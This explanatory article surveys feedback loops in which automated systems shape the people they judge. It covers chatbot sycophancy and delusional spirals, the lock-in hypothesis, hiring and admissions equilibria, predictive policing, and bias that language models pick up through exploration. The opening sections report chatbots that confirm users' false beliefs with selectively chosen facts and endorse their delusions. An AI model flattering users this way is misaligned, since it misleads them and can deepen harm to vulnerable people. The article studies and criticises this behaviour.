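Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of spirals but did not prevent them. In the model, when the user states the false claim, at least one of the two facts supports it 64% of the time, so an always-sycophantic chatbot can confirm it that often without lying. When she states the true claim, only 16% of replies support the false one. Once her confidence in the false claim passes about 71%, more than half of the replies support it on average. Starting from 50%, she crosses that point after receiving three more misleading facts than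 correct ones. If fewer than about 42% of replies are sycophantic, the facts she receives support the true claim more often than not, however confident she is, though an unlucky run can still mislead her.

In another version, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and estimated how sycophantic it was from its replies. Spirals were much rarer, but still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher rates, she noticed the pattern and discounted the replies. She found sycophancy harder to detect if the chatbot stuck to true facts.

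A general result in probability limits the informed user's risk. Someone who starts at even odds and applies Bayes' rule with a correct model of the source will reach odds of 99 to 1 for a false claim in at most one of 99 cases. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, her risk is therefore no more than about 1%. The uninformed user faces a much greater risk because she wrongly assumes that the chatbot is impartial. She is "ideal" only in the sense that she calculates correctly from her assumptions. She also has no other source of information, whereas a real user could ask a friend or a doctor.

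The simulations show a higher risk of a spiral, not a certainty. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, overstates this result by describing the work as proof that a spiral is "structurally guaranteed".

### Evidence from real conversations

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many of these people believed that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a scientific breakthrough. Software classified 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

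The researchers then estimated how much each side's delusional messages raised the odds of further ones. Their statistical model fitted the logs much less well without the chatbot's influence on the user.

| Influence | Turns until half of a message's influence is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |
| User on their own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
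| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did the most to keep a delusion going. This agrees with the arithmetic of the paranoia simulation, in which mutual influence alone was too weak to sustain growth.

The analysis shows which messages tend to follow which, but it doesn't prove influence. If a conversation turns to a delusional subject for some other reason, both sides will produce more delusional messages, and one side may seem to be influencing the other. The software also mislabeled messages: about a third of the user messages it flagged as delusional were not, according to most of the human raters. All 19 people had experienced delusions, and many belonged to a support group for people who felt that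 chatbots had harmed them, so the results can't show how common such spirals are.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (2026), a psychiatric case report, cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. We can't tell from this figure how many of them would have been ill anyway. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a November 2026 commentary by Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, concludes that nobody has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the reported suicides that followed heavy use.

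### The lock-in hypothesis

If one chatbot learns from millions of users and advises them all, the loop could affect a whole society. Qiu and colleagues call the possible result lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs dominates and persists while the alternatives die out.

In one formal model of this loop, the gain is the number of users times the trust in each direction between users and the AI. In numerical tests, the group's belief converged on the truth when the gain was 0.9, but settled on a false value in every run when the gain was 1.1.

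Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on a topic from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted another copy, which summarised the group's opinions but posed as an expert. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. However, the simulation supplied no new evidence about the topics, and the researchers told the agents how much to trust the expert. The agents and the expert were also all the same model, so opinions may have converged partly because of that model's own tendencies, as happens when models pass text along a chain.

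For a test on real-world data, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. This variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend in variety when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If new versions learn from users whom older versions have influenced, variety should begin to fall faster at each switch. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could test. Other measures gave weaker support, and for the last GPT-3.5 version only two of six showed a reliable drop. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed downwards, but only two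 of the results were reliable, and the result on the main measure was not.

Even a clear drop would not prove that the loop caused it. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and a change in its abilities or style could alter what people use the chatbot for. To isolate the loop's effect, researchers would need to compare versions trained with and without recent user data. The measure also tracks the subjects people raise, which can become less varied without anyone's beliefs changing. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

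### Changes to training and design

OpenAI says that editing the system prompt quickly reduced much of the GPT-4o update's harm, but it published no measurements. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over a model's behaviour even if users liked the model in trials. These changes address the weakness that let the update through, because users' approval would no longer decide whether a model is released.

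Making a model begin its replies with "wait a minute" is a smaller change that may also help. UNU reports that the Stanford team behind the advice experiments got more critical replies this way, though its article doesn't give the size of the effect. Changing only the tone is unlikely to work, since warm and neutral replies had the same effect on people's judgements. Telling people that an AI wrote the reply didn't protect them either.

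Warnings about sycophancy helped the simulated user, but real people may react differently. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling. They also cite studies in which some people noticed the flattery and welcomed it.

Most safety tests present a chatbot with a deluded user and check its reply. Mehta and colleagues argue that tests should also check whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion. Starting a new conversation might also stop the chatbot from endorsing the delusion, provided it has no memory of the old one. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though not generally.

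Hopkins and colleagues describe developers' safeguards as uneven and only partly transparent, and call for independent tests with validated measures of sycophancy. They still rely on Cheng and colleagues' 2025 tests for the prevalence of sycophancy, and those tests can't show whether later safeguards have worked.

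## Decisions that change the people being judged: the Microsoft Research model

While a chatbot's answers can change what its users believe, a hiring or admissions rule can change what people are able to do, because it affects whether training or study is worthwhile. If a company rarely hires qualified people from one town, residents have less reason to qualify, and the company will later find fewer qualified applicants there. Its low opinion of the town will then be accurate, so checking that opinion against current facts will show no bias. The harm is visible only when compared with what residents would have done under a different rule.

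*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) models this loop by extending a 1990s economic model of workplace discrimination. Liu began the project as an intern at Microsoft Research.

### A belief that makes itself true

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) imagine employers choosing which workers to promote to a demanding job. Employers can see whether a worker belongs to group B or group W, but they have only an imperfect signal, such as a test result, of whether the worker is qualified. Before the test, each worker decides whether to invest in becoming qualified. The cost of doing so varies from person to person, but its distribution is the same in both groups.

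In one version, qualified workers either pass the test or get an unclear result, and unqualified workers either fail or get an unclear result. The numbers in this example are invented. An unclear result is given to 60% of qualified workers and 30% of unqualified ones. Promotion is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' costs of qualifying are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 0.5 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 1 by promoting an unqualified one. Promoting workers with unclear results is then worthwhile for the employer only if at least half of all workers in their group are qualified.

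If employers promote these workers, qualifying raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30% to 100%. That increase is worth 0.7, so the 70% of workers whose costs are below 0.7 qualify. If employers turn them down, qualifying raises the chance from zero to 40%, and only 40% of workers qualify. Employers who believe that 70% of Ws and 40% of Bs are qualified will therefore be right about both groups, even though the groups started out identical. A single employer can't break the pattern by being more generous, because workers don't know which employer they will meet.

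Coate and Loury prove that affirmative action, which they define as promoting both groups at the same rate, must end such a stereotype in some cases, for example when the test reveals little. In other cases it can make the stereotype worse. Suppose that Ws make up 90% of the workers in the example. Without the policy, employers promote 79% of Ws and 16% of Bs. Employers can equalise the rates at the least loss by promoting some Bs who failed the test, which gives Bs less reason to qualify. The qualified share of Bs drops from 40% to 35%, then to 32%, and settles at 30%. By that point employers are promoting 57% of the Bs who fail. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium.

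Paying Bs a bonus for winning promotion works better in the example. A bonus of 0.3 raises the qualified share from 40% to 52%, so employers start promoting Bs with unclear results. The share then climbs to 91%. When the bonus ends, the share drops to 70%, which is still high enough for employers to keep their new policy. A bonus of 0.2 raises the share only to 48%, and the gain disappears when the bonus ends.

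Coate and Loury generally prefer such bonuses to subsidies for employers. A large enough subsidy leads employers to promote everyone, so nobody gains by qualifying. Bonuses fail, however, if employers promote no Bs, because no B expects to receive one. In that situation, Coate and Loury think affirmative action is the only way to make progress.

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) paid firms in a laboratory labour market to hire workers from the group the firms had been avoiding. The subsidies practically eliminated discrimination while they lasted, and their size and length made little difference. Coate and Loury's warning is about workers' effort and employers' beliefs over a longer period.

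### The update rule, with one case worked through

Coate and Loury assume that equally qualified people produce the same signals whichever group they belong to. Liu and colleagues drop this assumption because, for example, people who write recommendation letters describe competent men and women differently. In their model, the institution can also use any number of applicant features and any type of rule.

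Let πₐ be the share of group a that is qualified, w the reward for being accepted, and G(c) the share of people whose cost of qualifying is below c. For a rule θ, the true positive rate TPRₐ(θ) is the share of the group's qualified people whom the institution accepts, and the false positive rate FPRₐ(θ) is the share of its unqualified people whom the institution accepts. Qualifying is worth w times the difference between these rates, so in the next round

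πₐ(t + 1) = G(w × [TPRₐ(θ(t)) − FPRₐ(θ(t))])

Both rejecting qualified people and accepting unqualified people reduce the incentive to make an effort, because the first takes away the reward for effort and the second gives people the reward without it.

The institution chooses θ(t) to suit the current population. If it gains p from each correct acceptance and loses c from each wrong one, and nₐ is group a's share of the population, it maximises the sum over all groups of

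nₐ × [p × πₐ(t) × TPRₐ(θ) − c × (1 − πₐ(t)) × FPRₐ(θ)]

In one of the paper's own examples, applicants have a score between 0 and 1. Qualified people score above 0.4 in group 1 and above 0.8 in group 2, and scores are evenly spread within each range. The reward is 0.6, and costs again run evenly from 0 to 1. Assume also that the groups are equally large and that p equals c. For any threshold h between 0.4 and 0.8, the update rule reduces to

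π₁ = 1 − h and π₂ = 0.75h

Between 0.4 and 0.8, everyone from group 1 is qualified and nobody from group 2 is. The institution therefore lowers its threshold to 0.4 if π₁/0.6 is greater than (1 − π₂)/0.8, and raises it to 0.8 if π₁/0.6 is smaller. The table shows what happens from two similar starting points.

| Step | Start at 0.55 | Start at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified in groups 1 and 2 | 45% and 41% | 40% and 45% |
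| Institution's new threshold | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Qualified in groups 1 and 2 | 60% and 30% | 20% and 60% |
| All later rounds | No change | No change |

A small difference in the first threshold determines which group ends up behind. The loop also has an equal outcome, at a threshold of about 0.57 with 43% of each group qualified, but the slightest disturbance sends it to one of the unequal outcomes. The two unequal outcomes are both stable only if the reward is between 0.545 and 0.692. Below that range the threshold always ends at 0.8, and above it at 0.4.

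### Admissions thresholds of 1400 and 1500

Microsoft Research's *When bias begets bias*, a blog post by Liu, explains the model with a university that admits students by their score on the SAT, a US admissions test. Academically qualified students score above 1200 in a blue group and above 1500 in an orange group. The loop then runs as follows:

1. The university admits everyone who scores above 1400. This excludes some qualified blue students, so blue students have less reason to work towards qualifying.
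2. The next year, fewer qualified students score between 1200 and 1500.
3. Most of the remaining students in that range are unqualified orange students, so the university raises the threshold to 1500.
4. The higher threshold excludes more qualified blue students, and fewer of them try.

The result depends on costs and group sizes, which the post doesn't give. Suppose that qualified blue students' scores are spread evenly from 1200 to 1600 and unqualified orange students' from 400 to 1500, with the same reward and costs as in the previous example. At a threshold of 1400, half of the qualified blue students get in, so 30% of the blue group qualifies, compared with 55% of the orange group. If the groups are the same size and right and wrong admissions matter equally, the university would do best to lower its threshold to 1200.

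If the orange group is twice as large, the university moves its threshold to 1500, as the post describes. The qualified share then falls to 15% in the blue group and rises to 60% in the orange group. But with the same group sizes, a university that started at 1300 would lower its threshold to 1200. Whether the loop works against the blue group therefore depends on how many orange students there are and where the threshold started.

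### When no single rule suits every group

Liu and colleagues identify two causes of unequal equilibria. The admissions example has only one of them, which is that no single rule is best for every group. Within each group, a score perfectly separates qualified students from unqualified ones, but the cutoff differs between groups.

Inequality can arise this way even if neither group has a natural advantage. In another version of the model, applicants have several scores, and the best way to weight them differs between two equally large groups. If the best weightings are 45 degrees apart, and the reward and costs stay the same, a rule designed for one group leads 60% of that group and 30% of the other to qualify. A compromise rule would lead 45% of each group to qualify. But when correct acceptances matter more than wrong ones, the compromise is unstable, and the institution earns less from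 it than from either unequal rule.

When wrong acceptances matter more, the loop never settles. The institution adopts the rule tailored to the group with fewer qualified people, because that group has more people to screen out. In response, more people in that group become qualified, the other group falls behind, and the institution switches rules again. A researcher who looked at a single round would find a large gap between the groups, but which group was ahead would depend on the round.

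Separate rules for each group solve the problem in all these versions. With thresholds of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.8 for group 2, the institution makes no mistakes and 60% of each group qualifies. This is the highest share possible at that reward, so neither group is worse off.

### When qualification can't be read without error

The other cause is that the available information may not separate qualified from unqualified people, even within one group. The institution's best rule then depends on how many people in the group are already qualified, so a single group can have both a low and a high equilibrium, as in the example with unclear test results.

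Separate rules can then keep a group's qualified share low if it starts low. Suppose that 40% of Bs and 70% of Ws are qualified, and that Bs are a fifth of all workers. An employer with a separate rule for Bs turns down those with unclear results, and their qualified share stays at 40%. An employer who must use one rule for everyone sees that 64% of all workers are qualified, and so benefits from promoting everyone with an unclear result. Bs now have the same incentive to qualify as Ws, and 70% of them do.

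A shared rule doesn't always help, though. If Bs were four-fifths of the workers, only 46% of all workers would be qualified. The employer would then turn down everyone with an unclear result, and the qualified share of Ws would drop to 40%. In this example, the shared rule helps Bs only if they make up less than two-thirds of the workforce.

Subsidising the cost of qualifying is a more reliable remedy because it makes effort worthwhile for more people under any rule that rewards effort. Cutting Bs' costs by a quarter would raise their qualified share from 40% to 53%, enough to change the employer's rule. Liu and colleagues prove that for a single group, lower costs create an equilibrium with a higher qualified share, whether or not the institution judges people perfectly. When errors are common, the loop isn't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium.

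The subsidy has to pay for real qualifications. Liu and colleagues contrast tuition at a good school with test coaching, which can raise a student's score without making the student better prepared. They cite earlier research by Hu and colleagues in which subsidies for that kind of score-raising sometimes harmed the disadvantaged group.

### Simulations with real credit scores

To see what happens when errors are common, Liu and colleagues used summary statistics, broken down by race, of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. In every group, the scores of people who repaid their debts overlapped heavily with those of people who did not. Only these distributions came from data. The researchers invented the rest of the loop, including the costs and how people respond to a bank's decisions, and they warn against reading the results as policy advice.

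When costs were spread evenly, separate rules raised the final share of people able to repay among White and Asian borrowers and lowered it among Black and Hispanic borrowers, all by less than 3 percentage points. The effects were much larger when the researchers clustered costs around two values, chosen to give one group several stable equilibria. These simulations included only Asian and Hispanic borrowers, and the outcome depended on the initial share able to repay. If that share was too low or too high, separate rules left one group far less qualified than a shared rule would have.

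The researchers then varied the average cost for Black borrowers while keeping it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lower costs generally raised the final share of Black borrowers who could repay, under both shared and separate rules. Large subsidies reduced the share in other groups, and below an average cost of about 0.35, the share fell among Black borrowers too. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, the share of Black borrowers who could repay cycled without settling. A subsidy therefore may not lead to a better equilibrium even when one exists.

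### When poorly served users leave

People can also respond to a system by giving up on it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service whose developer retrains it on data from its remaining users. If λ is the number of users in a group, R their average error, ν(R) the share who stay and b the number of newcomers, then

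next λ = λ × ν(R) + b

Suppose the share of a group's users who leave each round equals the group's error rate, and 1,000 new people from each group arrive each round. A group with a 2% error rate settles at 50,000 users, and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000. Developers usually minimise the average error over all users, so the smaller group has little influence on the next version of the model.

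This loop can turn an equal start into an unequal result. In one example, users in one group want a setting of −1 and users in the other want 1. The developer chooses the average, and a user's error is the squared distance from it. When the groups are the same size, the average is zero and both are served equally badly. Hashimoto and colleagues show that this balance is unstable if the share of each group that stays is e^(−R), where R is the group's error. Their equations imply that a small imbalance between the groups grows by a factor of 3/e, or about 1.10, each round, so it would double in about seven rounds.

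They also simulated a classifier that started out similarly accurate for two groups of equal size. Random fluctuations eventually left one group with slightly fewer users, and the classifier began to favour the other. In most runs, the classifier's accuracy for the smaller group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

The researchers propose training on the worst-served users without needing to know who belongs to which group. The method ignores examples with an error below a chosen cut-off and penalises the square of any error above it. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80% for the group that would otherwise have fallen behind.

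The researchers then tested the remedy on a text autocomplete tool, using tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers retyped tweets with the tool's help and reported whether they would keep using it. The remedy raised median satisfaction with the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85. Scores for Standard American English fell slightly. The researchers assigned the tweets without regard to workers' dialects and simulated the later rounds from the workers' answers, so they did not observe real users leaving over time.

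Someone could manipulate the method by supplying deliberately difficult examples, which it can't distinguish from those of a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because the people for whom the errors are largest may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. The model treats all errors alike, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model a wrongful rejection and a wrongful acceptance affect different people's incentives.

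### Performative prediction as the general theory

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues proposed a general framework for such loops, called performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes two alternating steps: a developer fits a model, and using the model changes the data. The change can make a prediction false as well as true. For example, if an app sends enough drivers down the fastest route, that route becomes congested.

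A model is performatively stable if it is still the best fit for the data that result from using it. Liu and colleagues' equilibria have this property. Retraining leads to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to each change in the model. This condition is another version of a gain below 1.

Stability says little about whether a model is any good. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can even settle on the model with the highest error of all, and mentions that a low predicted grade may discourage a student from studying. As an invented example, suppose that a school gives every student the same predicted chance p of passing an exam, and that the share who pass is

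0.2 + 0.6p

| Prediction | Students who pass | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

Retraining moves any starting prediction closer to 50%, because the gain is 0.6. At 50% the prediction matches the pass rate exactly, but the squared error is at its highest. Predictions of 0% and 100% have equally small errors, so a school that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer predicting 100%, even though four times as many students would pass the exam as with a prediction of 0%.

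Checking predictions against results may not reveal such effects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to construct predictors that shape outcomes but whose predictions are computationally indistinguishable from those outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart.

The general theory of performative prediction doesn't cover every case in Liu and colleagues' paper. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), performative prediction assumes that people's responses change smoothly, while related models specify what people want and derive their responses from that. In the worked example, a small change in the share of qualified people moves the institution's threshold from 0.4 to 0.8, so results that rely on smooth changes don't apply.

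### Do people and institutions behave this way?

Liu and colleagues assume that people know how often the institution accepts qualified and unqualified members of their group, and that they become qualified whenever they would benefit overall. Real applicants have only rough impressions of both rates, but they respond to what they think an assessor wants. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants in total. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, job applicants who believed that an AI was assessing them emphasised their analytical abilities and played down intuition and emotion.

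This supports the idea that a decision system can change the people it judges, but the applicants only presented themselves differently, whereas people in the model change their qualifications. The applicants were also reacting to a general belief about AI, which may be wrong about a given system. The University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* warns that an employer could end up favouring applicants who present themselves in an AI-friendly way over those who best suit the job. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025), which compares theoretical models of such behaviour with chatbots' advice to applicants, assumes that real improvement usually takes more effort than manipulation. If so, some of the effort that Liu and colleagues expect to go into qualifications would go into appearances.

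Effort doesn't always lead to success, either. Liu and colleagues give the example of a competent business owner who defaults on a loan because of an economic shock. Being accepted can also harm people. In a lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), giving loans to people with low credit scores tends to lower their scores further, because more than half of them default.

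Liu and colleagues also assume that the institution knows its error rates exactly, although a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* drops this assumption and tests a learning method designed to handle these missing outcomes. In simulated lending, the method did best at equalising accuracy between groups. But when the aim was to equalise the share of qualified people, every method tested ended with a similarly large gap in both the lending and reoffending simulations.

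Rules that make each round's decisions fair are not a dependable solution. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which such rules failed to produce fairness over the whole period or even harmed the disadvantaged group. Other researchers therefore train decision systems on their long-term effects. In simulations based on home mortgages and on loans from Lending Club, an online lender, *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) trained lending policies to produce equal gains in qualification for both groups. These policies left smaller gaps in qualification than the alternatives tested. The borrowers were simulated, so the result may not hold if real borrowers respond to loans differently.

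## Decisions that determine what is observed next

Many institutions learn only from the cases they select, and then use what they learned to select the next ones. Banks see repayments only from the people they lend to, employers see how well people work only if they hire them, police patrols notice offences only where they go, and platforms see clicks only on the videos they show. Liu and colleagues' model produced inequality because people responded to an institution's rule. Selective observation can produce inequality even if nobody responds, because the institution never sees the cases that would correct its errors.

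How this goes wrong depends on what the system learns from. If it counts events, such as recorded crimes, then searching one place more produces more records there, which leads to more searching there next time. If it estimates success rates, as an employer might, it will soon correct an overestimate for one group, because it keeps hiring from that group, but it may never correct an underestimate for another, because it has stopped hiring from it.

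### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied the first kind of loop with police records from Oakland, California. They used an algorithm published by PredPol, a US company whose software police use to decide where to patrol. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. It divides a city into small squares and gives each one a baseline crime rate. Every recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate for its square, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks.

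In 2010, Oakland's police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them. Lum and Isaac estimated drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's, and found that it was fairly even across the city. When they ran a predictive policing algorithm for every day of 2011, it mostly picked places where the police had already made a disproportionate number of arrests. Extra patrols would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

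So far, the algorithm had only reproduced a slant in its data. To add feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The predicted gap between targeted places and the rest of the city was then larger than without feedback. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows that a loop is possible but not how strong it is in practice. The Markup (2021), a news site, also points out that the study did not involve predictions that police had used.

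### Two districts with almost equal crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the effect with a simple model. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends an officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Officers in the model have no prejudices and find crime at its true rate.

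Suppose patrols uncover a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 52.4% of them (11/21) to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share will instead approach 100%.

In a simplified version, police make 1,000 patrols a month. They split the patrols equally in the first month and after that divide them in proportion to the previous month's recorded crimes. The table gives average results.

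| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B | B's share of recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 | 57.1% |
| 6 | 383 | 617 | 38 | 68 | 63.9% |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 | 74.0% |
| 21 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 | 88.1% |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 | 99.2% |

The first month's records accurately reflect the districts' relative crime rates because the police patrolled both equally. From the second month on, B has more recorded crime partly because it has more patrols. The ratio of B's patrols to A's therefore grows by a factor of 1.1, the loop's gain, every month.

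The speed depends on how quickly the system discards old records. This version uses only the latest month's records, while the urn keeps them all, so each crime added to the urn changes the balance less than the one before. If the urn started with ten recorded crimes in each district, B's share would typically reach 90% only after several hundred billion recorded crimes. Over any realistic period, early chance would affect B's share more than the difference in crime would. With identical crime rates and the same ten records each, chance would determine B's long-run share, which would fall between 29% and 71% in 95% of cases.

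Real systems stop using old records, so Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations in which each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. They used Oakland's recorded drug crimes as the starting balls and Lum and Isaac's estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. When patrols were split between the two districts with the most recorded crime, the top district should have received 56.7% of them. Its share instead moved towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days. With PredPol's algorithm, trained on the previous 180 days, patrol shares varied wildly from one simulated year to another and did not settle at the correct level.

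### Discounting records from heavily patrolled places

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some records before they reach the algorithm. With two districts, the probability of discarding the record of a crime discovered by a patrol equals the share of patrols sent to the district where the crime was discovered.

In month 21 of the example, B has 87.1% of the patrols, so police drop 87.1% of its 96 records and keep about 12.4. They drop only 12.9% of A's 13 records and keep about 11.3. B now has 52.4% of the remaining records, so the next month's patrols return to the right split. In the simulations, this correction brought the urn to the true shares. PredPol's predictions also moved around the true shares but remained noisy.

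The correction discards 85 of the 109 records in that month. Survey statisticians have a less wasteful method that keeps every record but weights it in inverse proportion to its chance of being observed. A crime found in B would then count for about a seventh as much as one found in A. But reweighting can't create missing information. In month 21 the estimate for A would still rest on 13 crimes. If A had no patrols at all, there would be no records from A to reweight, so the method requires some patrols to continue there.

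Both methods correct for where officers go but not for what they do there. If officers in B record minor offences that they would ignore in A, B will have more recorded crime per patrol, and the correction will treat this as a real difference in crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail if recorded crime does not track actual crime.

### Crimes that the public reports

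A resident who calls the police about a burglary creates a record even if no patrol is nearby. Such reports don't depend on where police patrol, provided that patrols don't affect how often people call. Ensign and colleagues show that adding these reports to the data weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove the error.

The remaining error can be small. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight and the crime rates are again 10% and 11%, their formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, instead of the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, it gives 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Adding reports therefore makes the runaway loop settle within a few points of the correct split. This assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime, which is doubtful. Lum and Isaac note that reporting varies with how much a community trusts the police, so the reports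 may also be biased.

The distinction matters because most software that predicts where crime will occur relies on reported crimes such as burglary, robbery and assault, according to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). The Oakland simulations concerned drug arrests, which are close to a worst case because they depend heavily on where officers are.

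### Evidence from police departments

Brantingham and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department that ran from November 2011 to January 2013. Every day, officers received a map with 20 small areas to patrol when they had time. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst selected them on the other days. Officers did not know which kind of map they had.

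The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ reliably between days when police used the algorithm's maps and days when they did not. With the algorithm's maps, police made about twice as many arrests inside the marked areas, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

This is evidence against the idea that an algorithm makes arrests more racially unequal than an analyst does. It can't show that either was fair. The analysts' maps may also have been biased, and Brantingham and colleagues say they could not test whether arrests were biased overall. The design was also unsuited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same districts and added to the same crime records. Any bias that built up would have affected both.

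*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) examined PredPol's effects in a US jurisdiction with more than a million residents. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added burglaries to the crimes the software used, which changed the areas it selected for patrols. The software kept calculating the old selection but did not send it to officers. Jabri could therefore compare places that had received extra patrols with similar places that would have received them under the old settings.

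The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 selected areas, and Jabri found no evidence that the crime had moved nearby. But the patrols also widened racial disparities. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell, with no matching fall for Black people. Police also appeared to record more traffic incidents and arrest more Black people in them. These findings are less reassuring than those from Los Angeles, though the two studies made different comparisons. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the original report on the Los Angeles trial, whose authors Jabri describes as affiliated with PredPol.

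Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback depends on which crimes the software uses. If patrols deter robberies, fewer robberies enter the records and the software sends fewer patrols, which dampens the loop. If patrols lead officers to record more traffic offences, software that counts those offences sends more patrols. The software in this jurisdiction used serious crimes and reports of shots fired, not traffic offences, so the loop was probably dampening. This is an inference, because Jabri measured how patrols affected crime and arrests, not how the predictions changed afterwards.

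### How early luck becomes a stereotype

Employers usually care about their hires' success rate, not the number of successes, so they can avoid the police's counting problem. But they can still stop hiring from a group too soon to judge it accurately. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) proposed in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* that people can form stereotypes this way even about groups that do not differ.

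*Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do the same. Each model played a hiring consultant in an invented city with four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it saw a vacancy, chose between four applicants, one from each group, and learned whether the hire had succeeded. It earned a point for each success. The 20 jobs fell into four types, based on how much competence and warmth people associate with them. Doctors, for example, rank high on both and janitors rank low. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model didn't know this.

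The researchers measured how unevenly each group was spread over the four types of job. For a group whose shares of its hires in the four types are p₁ to p₄, the score is

2 + Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the stratification index is the average over groups and games. A group with a quarter of its hires in each type scores 0, a group split equally between two types scores 1, and a group confined to one type scores 2. Random hiring gives 0.25 and not 0, because a group with only about ten jobs will rarely have them spread evenly.

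| Who made the choices | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B, reasoning step by step | 0.89 |
| Average of the strongest models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4's index was over eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. None of the 16 models tested is still current, but the trend gives no reason to expect later models to do better unless their instructions change.

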